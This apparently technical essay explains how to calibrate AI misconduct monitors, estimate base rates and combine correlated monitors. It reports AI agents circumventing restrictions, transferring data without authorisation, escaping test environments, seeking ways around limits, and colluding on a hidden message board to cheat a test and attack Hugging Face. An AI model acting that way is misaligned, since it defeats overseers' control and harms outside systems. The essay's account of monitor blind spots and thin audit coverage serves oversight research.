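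The last two steps together swap one base rate for another, just as an overseer can do with a reported posterior. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the same correction for probabilities and test it. In one test, they trained a neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to data where one class made up only 10%. Correcting for the true shares raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. (They also show how to estimate the new shares from unlabelled data, which bears on estimating the deployment base rate.)

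The correction assumes that both misconduct and innocent transcripts in deployment look like those in the calibration set. Saerens and colleagues point out that this requires choosing calibration cases only by their labels. A company that builds its set from transcripts its reviewers have already opened breaks this rule, because reviewers mostly open transcripts with high scores. The innocent transcripts in the set will then look unusually suspicious, so the ratios for high scores will be too low.

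### Logistic or isotonic

Fitting a logistic curve, as in the example, is called Platt scaling and involves estimating only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of misconduct never falls as the score rises. It starts with the share of misconduct at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the share falls. For example, if 60% of the 6s and 55% of the 7s are misconduct, it gives both scores their pooled share.

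Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a study of ordinary machine-learning classifiers, it beat Platt scaling in 18 of 20 conditions. But it can learn noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested both methods on language models that judge other models' answers, and found that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take only a few distinct values. *NEXUS* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' plans before they act, uses Platt scaling because it is steadier on a small calibration set.

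Isotonic regression has a worse problem at the top of the scale. If every calibration transcript that scored 10 happened to be misconduct, the curve assigns that score a probability of 100% and an infinite likelihood ratio. Monitor scores are usually coarse and calibration sets usually contain few misconduct cases, so a logistic curve is the better default. A designer with thousands of labelled cases and a finer score can try both.

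Neither method makes the monitor better at distinguishing misconduct from innocent behavior. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), Platt scaling cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the best threshold were exactly as good as before. Platt scaling keeps the transcripts in the same order, so for any threshold on the original score, there is a threshold on the scaled score that selects the same transcripts. Calibration gives the overseer a number they can interpret and combine with a base rate.

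### One ratio for each band

Dividing the scores into bands is simpler than fitting a curve. For each band, the designer divides the share of misconduct transcripts that fall in it by the share of innocent transcripts that do. The ratio needs no correction for the mix of misconduct and innocent transcripts in the calibration set, because each share is calculated within its own group.

Laboratory medicine has calculated likelihood ratios for bands of test results for decades. *Likelihood Ratio Approach and Clinical Interpretation of Laboratory Tests* (Fierz and Bossuyt, 2021) explains the method with the ROC curve, which plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. A band's likelihood ratio is the slope of the straight line between the points on the curve where the band begins and ends. In the running example, the strong band runs from the origin to a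 false positive rate of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 40%, a slope of 4,000. The weak band runs from there to 1% and 90%, a slope of about 50. The line from the origin to that last point has a slope of 90, which is the likelihood ratio for any alert, regardless of band. As the bands get narrower, their slopes approach the slope of the curve itself, which gives a likelihood ratio for each exact score.

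A result just above the threshold can be evidence of innocence. Fierz and Bossuyt describe an automated test for antibodies linked to rheumatic disease. Near the manufacturer's cut-off for a positive result, the likelihood ratio was about 0.1, so people without the disease were about ten times as likely to get that result as people with it. The same can happen with a monitor if its designer sets a low threshold to avoid missing misconduct. If 0.3% of misconduct transcripts and 0.5% of innocent ones get the lowest scores that trigger an alert, those alerts have a likelihood ratio of 0.6. Reporting a single ratio of 90 for all alerts would wrongly present them as strong evidence of misconduct.

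Likelihood ratios also put different tests on one scale. Fierz and Bossuyt list eight commercial tests, each with its own units, for the antibodies found in a group of blood vessel diseases. A likelihood ratio of 10 corresponded to a reading of 2.8 on one test, 13.8 on another and 48.5 on a third. A company with monitors built on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 has the same problem comparing one monitor's 2s and 7s with the other's, and it could also solve it by converting the scores to likelihood ratios.

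Narrow bands need more data, because each band must contain enough cases to count. Bands are a good choice when the designer expects only three or four useful levels of evidence, and a logistic curve is better when there are too few cases to fill them. Monitor vendors should publish the score at each point of the ROC curve along with the curve itself. Test makers often leave the scores out, so nobody else can work out the ratios.

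### Checking the ratios

The designer then needs to test the ratios on labelled transcripts that were not used to set them. The usual measure is the **log-likelihood-ratio cost**, or Cllr, which Brümmer and du Preez proposed for recognising speakers by voice. They wanted to grade the evidence independently of each user's base rate and stakes. The field later adopted ratios as its normal output. In its 2012 speaker recognition evaluation, the US standards institute NIST required a log likelihood ratio for every comparison and dropped the yes-or-no decision, because users can derive the decision from the ratio.

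The cost is

**Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over misconduct cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over innocent cases]**

A perfect monitor scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. A score above 1 means the monitor's reports are worse than none. Stronger misleading ratios raise the score more. An innocent transcript with a ratio of 2 adds 1.6 to the total for innocent transcripts before averaging, while one with a ratio of 4,000 adds 12.

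The cost also splits into two parts. To measure them, the designer refits the ratios with isotonic regression on the test cases themselves, which gives the best calibration possible without changing the order of the scores. The cost that remains after refitting comes from poor separation, and the amount removed comes from poor calibration. A better curve can remove only the part due to calibration.

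No particular value of the log likelihood ratio cost counts as good. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems that produce likelihood ratios. Values for speaker recognition alone ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, and the choice of dataset may explain more of that range than the quality of the method. The measure is best used to compare two monitors on the same transcripts.

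Cllr understates the value of separate evidence bands when misconduct is rare, because it is calculated as if the prior odds were even. In the running example, Cllr is 0.277 if the monitor reports the strong and weak bands separately and 0.281 if it reports only alerts. The difference is small because, at even odds, a ratio of 50 already means a 98% probability, so raising it to 4,000 adds little. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same two ratios mean probabilities of 0.5% and 29%.

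The remedy is to grade the posteriors at the deployment base rate. The designer replaces each LR in the formula with the posterior odds, and the weights of one half with the shares of misconduct and innocent transcripts. Van Lierop and colleagues mention the empirical cross-entropy plot, which shows the formula's result across a range of base rates. Dividing that result by the value for reporting only the base rate puts it back on a scale where 1 is uninformative. The example monitor then scores 0.51 with the two bands and 0.63 without them.

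### Staged misconduct

All of these methods need labelled misconduct, and real cases are scarce. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from the company's deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Designers therefore stage misconduct. AutoMonitor-Bench provokes it with planted hints and loopholes, and Apollo had a language model edit failures into real coding sessions.

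If staged misconduct is easier to spot than real misconduct, the ratios will be too high. Correcting the base rate can't fix this, because the correction assumes that each class still looks the same. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* gives the same warning about such corrections in general.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments show how large the error could be. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to spot insecure code. On new examples, it missed 0.3% of the insecure code and had a false alarm rate of 2.9%, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of 34 and the absence of an alert had a ratio of 0.003. On specification gaming in code, the same monitor missed 90% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 1%. An alert still had a ratio of about 10, but the absence of an alert had a ratio of 0.9, which made it almost no evidence against misconduct. A designer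 who had calibrated only on insecure code would have told overseers that the absence of an alert cuts the odds of misconduct by a factor of about 300.

Designers can check for this problem by staging several kinds of misconduct, fitting the curve without one of them, and testing on that one. If the ratios fall sharply, the monitor should report the lower ratios to overseers.

The score distribution for innocent transcripts is easier to estimate, because a company can use its own everyday transcripts, nearly all of which are innocent. The few that aren't can still distort the estimate for high scores. In the running example, the strong band contains 100 innocent transcripts and 40 cases of misconduct. If the designer counted all 140 as innocent, the false positive rate would be 0.014% and the ratio about 2,900 instead of 4,000. Reading those 140 transcripts and labelling them correctly would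 fix most of the error.

### How many innocent transcripts

A high likelihood ratio needs a very low false positive rate, and proving that a rate is very low takes a lot of data. Suppose the true rate is f and the designer tests n innocent transcripts. The chance of seeing no false alarms at all is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × f)

If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n innocent transcripts falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. A designer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that f is below 3/n. To show that f is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000 innocent transcripts with no false alarms.

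After only 1,000 benign cases, the overseer's best guess in the earlier example was that 0.1% of benign cases fall in the band, but the rate could be as high as 0.3%. If the band catches 40% of misconduct, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 133, and a posterior of 29% would drop to 1.3%. Even if the band caught all misconduct, the data couldn't support a ratio above about 333. The number of misconduct cases matters much less. If 40 out of 100 fall in the band, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%, which changes the ratio by a quarter at most.

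*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to calibrating speaker recognition systems, uses a stricter rule of thumb. The calibration data and the test data should each produce at least 30 false alarms and 30 misses at every threshold of interest. At the strong band's threshold, each dataset would need about 300,000 innocent transcripts to produce 30 false alarms, but only 50 cases of misconduct to produce 30 misses.

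These figures assume that the transcripts are independent. Thirty thousand runs of the same few tasks give much weaker evidence than runs of 30,000 different tasks. The designer also has to fix the threshold before the test, because if they try many thresholds and keep the one without false alarms, its clean record is partly due to luck.

A logistic curve hides the shortage of data because it gives a ratio for every score, including scores that no innocent transcript in the set received. The designer should cap the reported ratio at what the counts can support. With 1,000 innocent transcripts, that means reporting "at least 130" rather than "4,000".

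### Detectors trained only on normal behaviour

Some monitors are built without examples of misconduct, which are scarce. An anomaly detector, for instance, learns what normal transcripts look like and gives high scores to unusual ones. It can estimate how probable a score is if the agent is innocent, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It can't estimate the numerator, which is how probable that score is if the agent is misbehaving, because it has no information about what misconduct looks like.

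Such a detector can report a **p-value**, the probability that an innocent transcript would get a score at least this high. The designer scores n innocent transcripts and counts the k that score as high as the new one or higher. The p-value is then

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

About 100 of every million innocent transcripts will have a p-value of 0.0001 or lower, so a p-value of 0.0001 does not mean there is a 0.01% chance that the agent is innocent. An agent might get a p-value that low because it writes in a rare programming language. If misbehaving and innocent agents are equally likely to use that language, the true likelihood ratio is 1.

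The p-value sets an upper limit on the strength of the evidence. The probability of a score at least as high as the one observed, given misconduct, can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio for a score in that range is at most 1/p. With p = 0.0001 the limit is 10,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the posterior probability of misconduct is then at most about 50%, and it could be anywhere below that.

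An **e-value** is a number, never negative, whose average over innocent cases is at most 1. Large e-values are therefore rare among innocent transcripts, and no more than 1 in 100 can have an e-value of 100 or above. One way to get an e-value from a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

which turns 0.0001 into 50, far below the ceiling of 10,000.

Every true likelihood ratio is an e-value, because its average over innocent cases is 1, though not every e-value is a likelihood ratio. An innocent agent has at most a 1 in 50 chance of getting an e-value of 50 or more, but such a score doesn't mean that misconduct makes the observation 50 times more probable. An overseer who multiplies the prior odds by an e-value is trusting the designer's guess about what misconduct looks like.

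The designer can estimate how often misconduct scores above a threshold by running the detector on labelled misconduct, even though the detector never trained on any. If 20 of 50 staged cases score above a threshold that 0.01% of innocent transcripts exceed, the likelihood ratio is 4,000, subject to the same doubts about staged cases as any other monitor's. Until someone does this, the monitor should report the result to the overseer as "more unusual than 99.99% of normal transcripts", without a probability of misconduct.

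## Estimating how often misconduct occurs

Calculating a posterior requires a base rate as well as a calibrated likelihood ratio, and the base rate is harder to measure. A company can stage misconduct to measure what share of it a monitor catches, but it can't learn from staged cases how often agents misbehave on their own.

The team first has to decide what counts as a case and whether to count completions (single responses) or whole transcripts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's offline monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. The first ceiling is 50 times the second. If each transcript has 100 completions, misconduct in 0.01% of completions could affect up to 1% of transcripts.

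### Counting confirmed cases

The simplest estimate divides the number of cases that reviewers confirm in a band by the share of all misconduct that falls in that band. In the running example, the strong band holds 140 of the million transcripts. Suppose reviewers read all 140 and find 40 cases. If the monitor puts 40% of misconduct in that band, there were about 40 / 0.4 = 100 cases in all, or 1 in 10,000 transcripts.

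The weak point is the 40%, which comes from staged misconduct. If the monitor puts only 20% of real misconduct in the strong band, there were 200 cases. This error doesn't change the strong band's posterior, because halving the sensitivity doubles the estimated base rate and halves the likelihood ratio. That posterior is 40 out of 140, or 29%. A team that has read every alert in a band can print this share beside the band's next alert without estimating a base rate, as long as the agents and their work stay the same. It needs the base rate for whatever it hasn't read, such as the 9,949 weak-band alerts.

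### Auditing unflagged transcripts

Reviewers who read only alerts miss any misconduct that didn't trigger one. To find it, the team has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Most such audits will find nothing, and the 3/n bound for false alarms applies here too. If an audit of 1,000 unflagged transcripts finds no misconduct, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate among all unflagged transcripts is below 0.3%. In the example, that allows for almost 3,000 missed cases, when the actual number is ten. To lower that limit to 100, the team would have to read 30,000 transcripts without finding a case, which would cost $1.5 million at $50 each. Finding one case in 1,000 hardly helps, because the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

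A team can estimate the rate more precisely from the same amount of reading if it reads, say, one in ten of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of those that scored lower. It then counts each case it finds as ten or 1,000, depending on which group the case came from. The team still needs to sample the lower-scoring group, because the misconduct that the monitor is worst at detecting may get the lowest scores.

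An audit also covers only the transcripts that the team thought to include. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access.

### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which starts from the fact that flags are a mixture of true and false alerts:

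flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives

**base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

The example monitor flags 10,089 of the million transcripts, or 1.0089%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the base rate is

(0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001

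This is the right answer, 1 in 10,000, but only because we knew the false positive rate exactly. The top line is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in either one swamps it:

| False positive rate the team assumes | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1 in 820 |
| 0.99% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1% (correct) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.01% | Below zero |

To estimate the base rate to within 50% either way, the team would have to measure the false positive rate on about 19 million innocent transcripts. Even then, a single batch of a million transcripts would be too small for that precision, because the number of false alerts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, and the monitor caught only 90 real cases.

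If the false positive rate is measured on everyday transcripts, and all of them are assumed to be free of misconduct, it will equal the flag rate. The correction then gives a base rate of zero, whatever the agents did.

The correction works better when a good share of the flags are true alerts. For the strong band alone, the flag rate is 0.014%, the false positive rate is 0.01% and the sensitivity is 40%. If the team overestimates the false positive rate by a tenth, its estimate of how often misconduct occurs falls only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 13,000.

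### Reporting a range

Suppose the team knows only that the base rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A strong-band alert then means an 80% chance of misconduct if the rate is 1 in 1,000, 29% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 4% if it is 1 in 100,000. The monitor should report "29%, but anywhere from 4% to 80%", because 29% alone would hide how little the team knows about the base rate.

The whole range is above the 0.25% threshold for a review, so the transcript is worth opening. The 20% threshold for halting the agent falls inside the range, so the overseer's decision on whether to halt it depends on whether misconduct is more common than about 1 in 16,000, which the team's next audit has to determine.

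The number of strong-band alerts can narrow the range of possible base rates. A million transcripts would produce about 500 of them at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 140 at 1 in 10,000 and 104 at 1 in 100,000. A team that counts 140 can rule out 1 in 1,000. Ruling out 1 in 100,000 is harder, because that base rate would also produce about 140 alerts if the false positive rate were about a third higher than the team thinks.

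If the designer has to print one number and considers the three rates equally likely, they should average the rates rather than the posteriors. The average rate is about 1 in 2,700, which gives a posterior of 60%. Averaging the three posteriors gives 37%, which is too low because a strong-band alert is itself more likely when misconduct is common. (Bickel's method gave 29% for the same range, but it is meant for cases where nobody can attach weights to the rates.)

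### Why the rate moves

The base rate depends on what agents are doing and what they have access to. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in seven of the runs it searched, a rate of 1 in 69 million. All seven were security tests built by the same outside partner, with internet access left open by mistake. The first search covered 141,000 transcripts and included six of the seven, a rate of about 1 in 24,000.

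The rate can be much higher. The Record reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, or 8%. The institute had disabled the safety classifiers and given the agents internet access to test their full capabilities. After a strong-band alert, the chance of misconduct would be 0.006% at the first of these rates, about 15% at the second and 99.7% at the third.

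The rate of misconduct also changes with new models. Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a simulated test, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The test was designed to elicit misconduct, so neither figure is a base rate for ordinary work, but the prior odds differ by a factor of about nine between the older model and the newer ones.

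A newer model can also misbehave more often than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured the behaviour, and the company paused internal access until it had added safeguards. A base rate estimated from the earlier models would have been too low for this one from the first day.

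Safeguards can also lower the rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment and ends the task. Fewer escapes should then succeed, so a rate from before the classifier was added would be too high. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that findings about internal monitoring go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their set-ups. A monitor should therefore show the model and period its base rate comes from, and the team should widen the range whenever it deploys a new model.

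### Misconduct in clusters

An average rate can also mislead because misconduct may occur all at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test.

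Between about 1% and 7% of all the agents therefore joined the attack, and 58% of those on the board did. Suppose a company like the one in the example has 100 cases of misconduct a month for a year, plus one incident with 700 more. Its average rate is about 1 in 6,300, which is too high for the quiet months and far too low for the incident.

During an incident, the team should switch to a base rate for that incident. With a prior of 58%, a weak-band alert from the example monitor would mean a 99% chance that the agent had joined the attack. Without an alert, the chance would still be 12%. These figures assume that the monitor's likelihood ratios still hold, which they might not, because the other 500 agents on the board were there to cheat and their transcripts would look suspicious too.

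Clusters also weaken the evidence from a clean record. A million innocent transcripts from quiet weeks contain almost no information about how often incidents happen, because the relevant count is the number of weeks. After 26 weeks without an incident at a company, the 3/n bound still allows about six incidents a year.

An incident can also raise flags faster than reviewers can assess them. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, 5,000 flags reach a team that reads 50 transcripts a week, which creates a backlog of almost two years. AI can speed up the reading, but the AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

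### PreAct-Bench's 8%

Researchers who test monitors usually have no base rate for misconduct by AI agents, so they have to use a rate from a related setting. *PreAct-Bench*, which tests whether monitors can predict from the early steps of a plan that it will end in something unethical, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of chatbot queries that earlier studies found to be malicious. The paper acknowledges that malicious requests from users differ from misbehaviour by models, but uses the figure as the closest available proxy.

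Since the paper gives the base rate, we can divide it out and put in another:

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 6 | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 45% | 9 | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% | 95 | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 90% | 99 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | Unknown | Unknown |

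*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the monitors tested met both conditions, even at a misconduct rate of 8%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 99% of the alerts from two monitors that look reliable in the third column would be false.

GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it raised no false alarms on the test set. But the set had only about 1,000 ethical plans, so the true false positive rate could still be 0.3%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 230, and the precision would be 95% at the assumed base rate and 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

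An 8% base rate is reasonable for some settings and happens to match the rate in the AI Security Institute's evaluation runs, but it is probably far too high for a company's everyday coding agents.

### What companies disclose

The companies' figures mostly count flags and reviews rather than confirmed cases. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the Anthropic platform behind the 100,000 weekly flags produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million. From OpenAI's disclosures in March 2026, they infer that the company escalated between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts for review. IT Brief UK reported that many of those came from deliberate tests, so escalated cases of real misconduct must be rarer than that. These figures also exclude any misconduct that the monitor missed.

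To estimate the base rate from confirmed cases, an outsider would need to know what share of misconduct reaches a reviewer. Suppose Anthropic's reviewers confirmed five cases among the 50 transcripts they read in a week. If half of all misconduct reached them, there would be ten cases a week, or about 1 in 7.5 million transcripts. If only 1% did, there would be 500, or 1 in 150,000.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes that share. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious cases. It concludes that outsiders can't assess how well either company's offline monitoring works, and it knows of no other company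 that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies report what share of model outputs they monitor, what share of staged attacks reach human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. These numbers are needed to convert a count of confirmed cases into a base rate. The conversion works only if the staged attacks resemble real ones, which GovAI also asks for.

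The reviewers' accuracy is the least known of the three. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review alerts, and suggest testing them by planting flaws in agents' work, much as the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto its screeners' X-ray feeds.

### Leaving the base rate out

Sometimes nobody can estimate the base rate to within a factor of 100. A new model has no history, and a company that has never confirmed a case of sabotage has only an upper bound on how often sabotage occurs. If the base rate could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the posterior after a strong-band alert lies between 0.04% and 80%. That range is little help, so the monitor should report the likelihood ratio with the break-even base rate for each decision.

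Overseers usually know less about the base rate than the monitor's team does, and their experience can mislead them. A reviewer who reads only strong-band transcripts finds misconduct in 29% of them. If the reviewer takes 29% as the base rate and applies the ratio of 4,000 to the next alert, they will be 99.9% sure that the agent committed misconduct. This counts the evidence twice, because the 29% comes from transcripts that were already selected for strong evidence.

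An overseer with no base rate in mind may treat guilt and innocence as equally likely before the alert. In the example, that makes the prior odds about 10,000 times too high. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is still much closer, so a team that has a rough range should give it to the overseer.

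## Combining reports from several monitors

A company can run several monitors on the same transcript, or have one monitor score every step an agent takes. A person or a program then has to combine the reports into one. The arithmetic is simple if the monitors make mistakes independently, but monitors built on language models mostly don't.

### Multiplying and adding

The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Suppose monitors A and B each put a transcript in their weak band, which has a ratio of 50, and the base rate of misconduct is the usual 1 in 10,000. Together, the two reports are 50 × 50 = 2,500 times more probable if there was misconduct than if there was not. The posterior odds are 2,500 to 9,999, a probability of 20%. Either report alone would give 0.5%.

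Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add. In his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), Turing gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts have ratios of 2.7, 2.4 and 10 in favour of heart failure. Turing measured evidence in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), so they add 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, or 18.1 in total. On the same scale, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is −40 decibans and a weak-band report is worth 17. Two such reports bring the total to −6, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 20% again.

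Turing's condition is that the pieces of evidence are independent both when the theory is true and when it is false. For monitors, this means that monitor A's report must not help predict monitor B's, either among transcripts with misconduct or among innocent ones.

Multiplying posteriors counts the base rate more than once, as it did in the coin example. Here, each monitor reports 0.5%, or odds of about 1 to 200. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 40,000, so after two alerts the agent looks four times less suspicious than before anyone checked. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correction for two reports that share a base rate π:

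**combined odds = odds from A × odds from B × (1 − π) / π**

The last factor, 9,999, turns 1 to 40,000 back into 1 to 4. A third report would require multiplying by it again. As with calibration, the mistake of omitting the factor doesn't show up on balanced test data, because the factor is then 1 and two independent reports of 80% correctly combine to 94% without it.

Averaging the two posteriors gives 0.5%, as if B had added nothing. Tammet and colleagues explain that averaging suits a different problem, where only one of several alternatives applies. Suppose a company's rule is ambiguous, and an action has a 30% chance of being misconduct on one reading and 80% on the other. If the readings are equally likely, the probability of misconduct is the average, 55%.

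### When monitors repeat each other

Suppose the company runs two copies of the same monitor, and both report the strong band. The correct probability is still 29%, because the second copy was certain to agree with the first and so added no evidence. Multiplying 4,000 by 4,000 and then by the prior odds would wrongly give odds of 1,600 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

The rule that works for any two monitors is

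**ratio for both reports = A's ratio × B's ratio given what A reported**

B's ratio has to come from transcripts on which A has already given its report. The ratio is 1 if B is a copy of A, and B's usual ratio if the two monitors are independent.

A team can measure it on transcripts that its reviewers have already labelled. In the running example, A's strong band holds 40 cases of misconduct and 100 innocent transcripts. Suppose B puts 32 of the 40 cases and 20 of the 100 innocent transcripts in its own strong band. B's ratio is then 80% divided by 20%, or 4, compared with 4,000 on transcripts that A hadn't read. The two reports together have a ratio of 16,000, and the posterior rises from 29% to 62% (32 out of 52).

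Most of the loss in evidence comes from the shared false alarms. Because B repeats 20% of A's false alarms, its report can't multiply the odds of misconduct by more than 5, even if B catches everything that A caught. To multiply the odds by the full 4,000, B would have to repeat only about 1 in 10,000 of A's false alarms while still catching 40% of the misconduct.

### How far models' errors coincide

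Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

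Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

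effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

These three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. However many judges a company adds, that number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

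A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to tell which one. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested monitors of AI-written code and found that better monitors agreed more, mixing model families brought no measurable gain in detection, and no panel chosen for low correlation beat the best single monitor.

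Mixing strong and weak models may increase independence more than mixing models from different companies. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Designers shouldn't use the effective number to calculate a joint likelihood ratio, because that number reflects errors of all kinds, while the value of two strong-band reports depends on a few rare false alarms. Two monitors could have nearly uncorrelated errors overall and still both raise false alarms on the same strange but harmless transcripts.

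### Correcting for the overlap

With enough labelled transcripts, the best remedy is to fit one calibrated model on all the scores:

log odds = a + b₁ × A's score + b₂ × B's score

The designer then subtracts the log odds of misconduct in the calibration set, as with a single monitor. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* fits such weights for speaker recognition systems, and *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) does the same for evidence about who wrote a text.

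The fit reduces the weights of monitors that overlap. The calibration curve in the earlier example was −7 + 1.25 × score. With two copies of that monitor, the fit would keep the −7 and split the 1.25 between the copies, so two scores of 8 would still give a ratio of 20. Multiplying the copies' ratios would instead give about 400.

Fitted weights can look odd. *I4U System Description for NIST SRE'20 CTS Challenge* (2022), which describes a large combination of speaker recognition systems, reports that good systems can contribute little when many similar ones are present. Some systems had negative weights because they corrected an overconfident total. The weights apply only to that set of systems, so a company that replaces one monitor has to refit them all.

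Sample size also limits the ratio that can be supported for a combination of monitors. If 30,000 innocent transcripts produce no joint false alarms, the true joint rate could still be 0.01%. Since 32% of misconduct falls in both strong bands, the data support a joint ratio of only about 3,200, which is less than the 4,000 claimed for A alone.

A designer with less data can multiply each log likelihood ratio by a discount weight before adding them. A weight of 1 treats the monitors as independent, and a weight of 1/n treats n monitors as repeating each other. The ratio of 16,000 in the example corresponds to a weight of about 0.58. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the result of using weights of 1/n as the posterior of someone whose evidence was only as strong as the experts' average. The designer should apply the weights before adding the base rate, or they will distort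 the base rate too.

If nobody knows how the monitors overlap, the program can average their likelihood ratios. Every true likelihood ratio is an e-value, and an average of e-values is still an e-value however dependent they are. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), no other rule that treats the inputs alike does essentially better when the dependence is unknown. If two copies of a monitor both report 4,000, the average is correctly 4,000. Averaging limits false alarms, but it doesn't count agreement as extra evidence, so two independent reports of 50 also average to 50.

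Companies can also reduce the overlap in monitors' errors by giving each monitor different things to read. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested AI monitors that approve payments. Requiring approval from monitors reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at equal safety. For coding agents, one monitor could read the transcript and another the network logs. An unusual but legitimate task might still look suspicious in both, so the team should also check these monitors for shared false alarms.

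### Evidence that builds up

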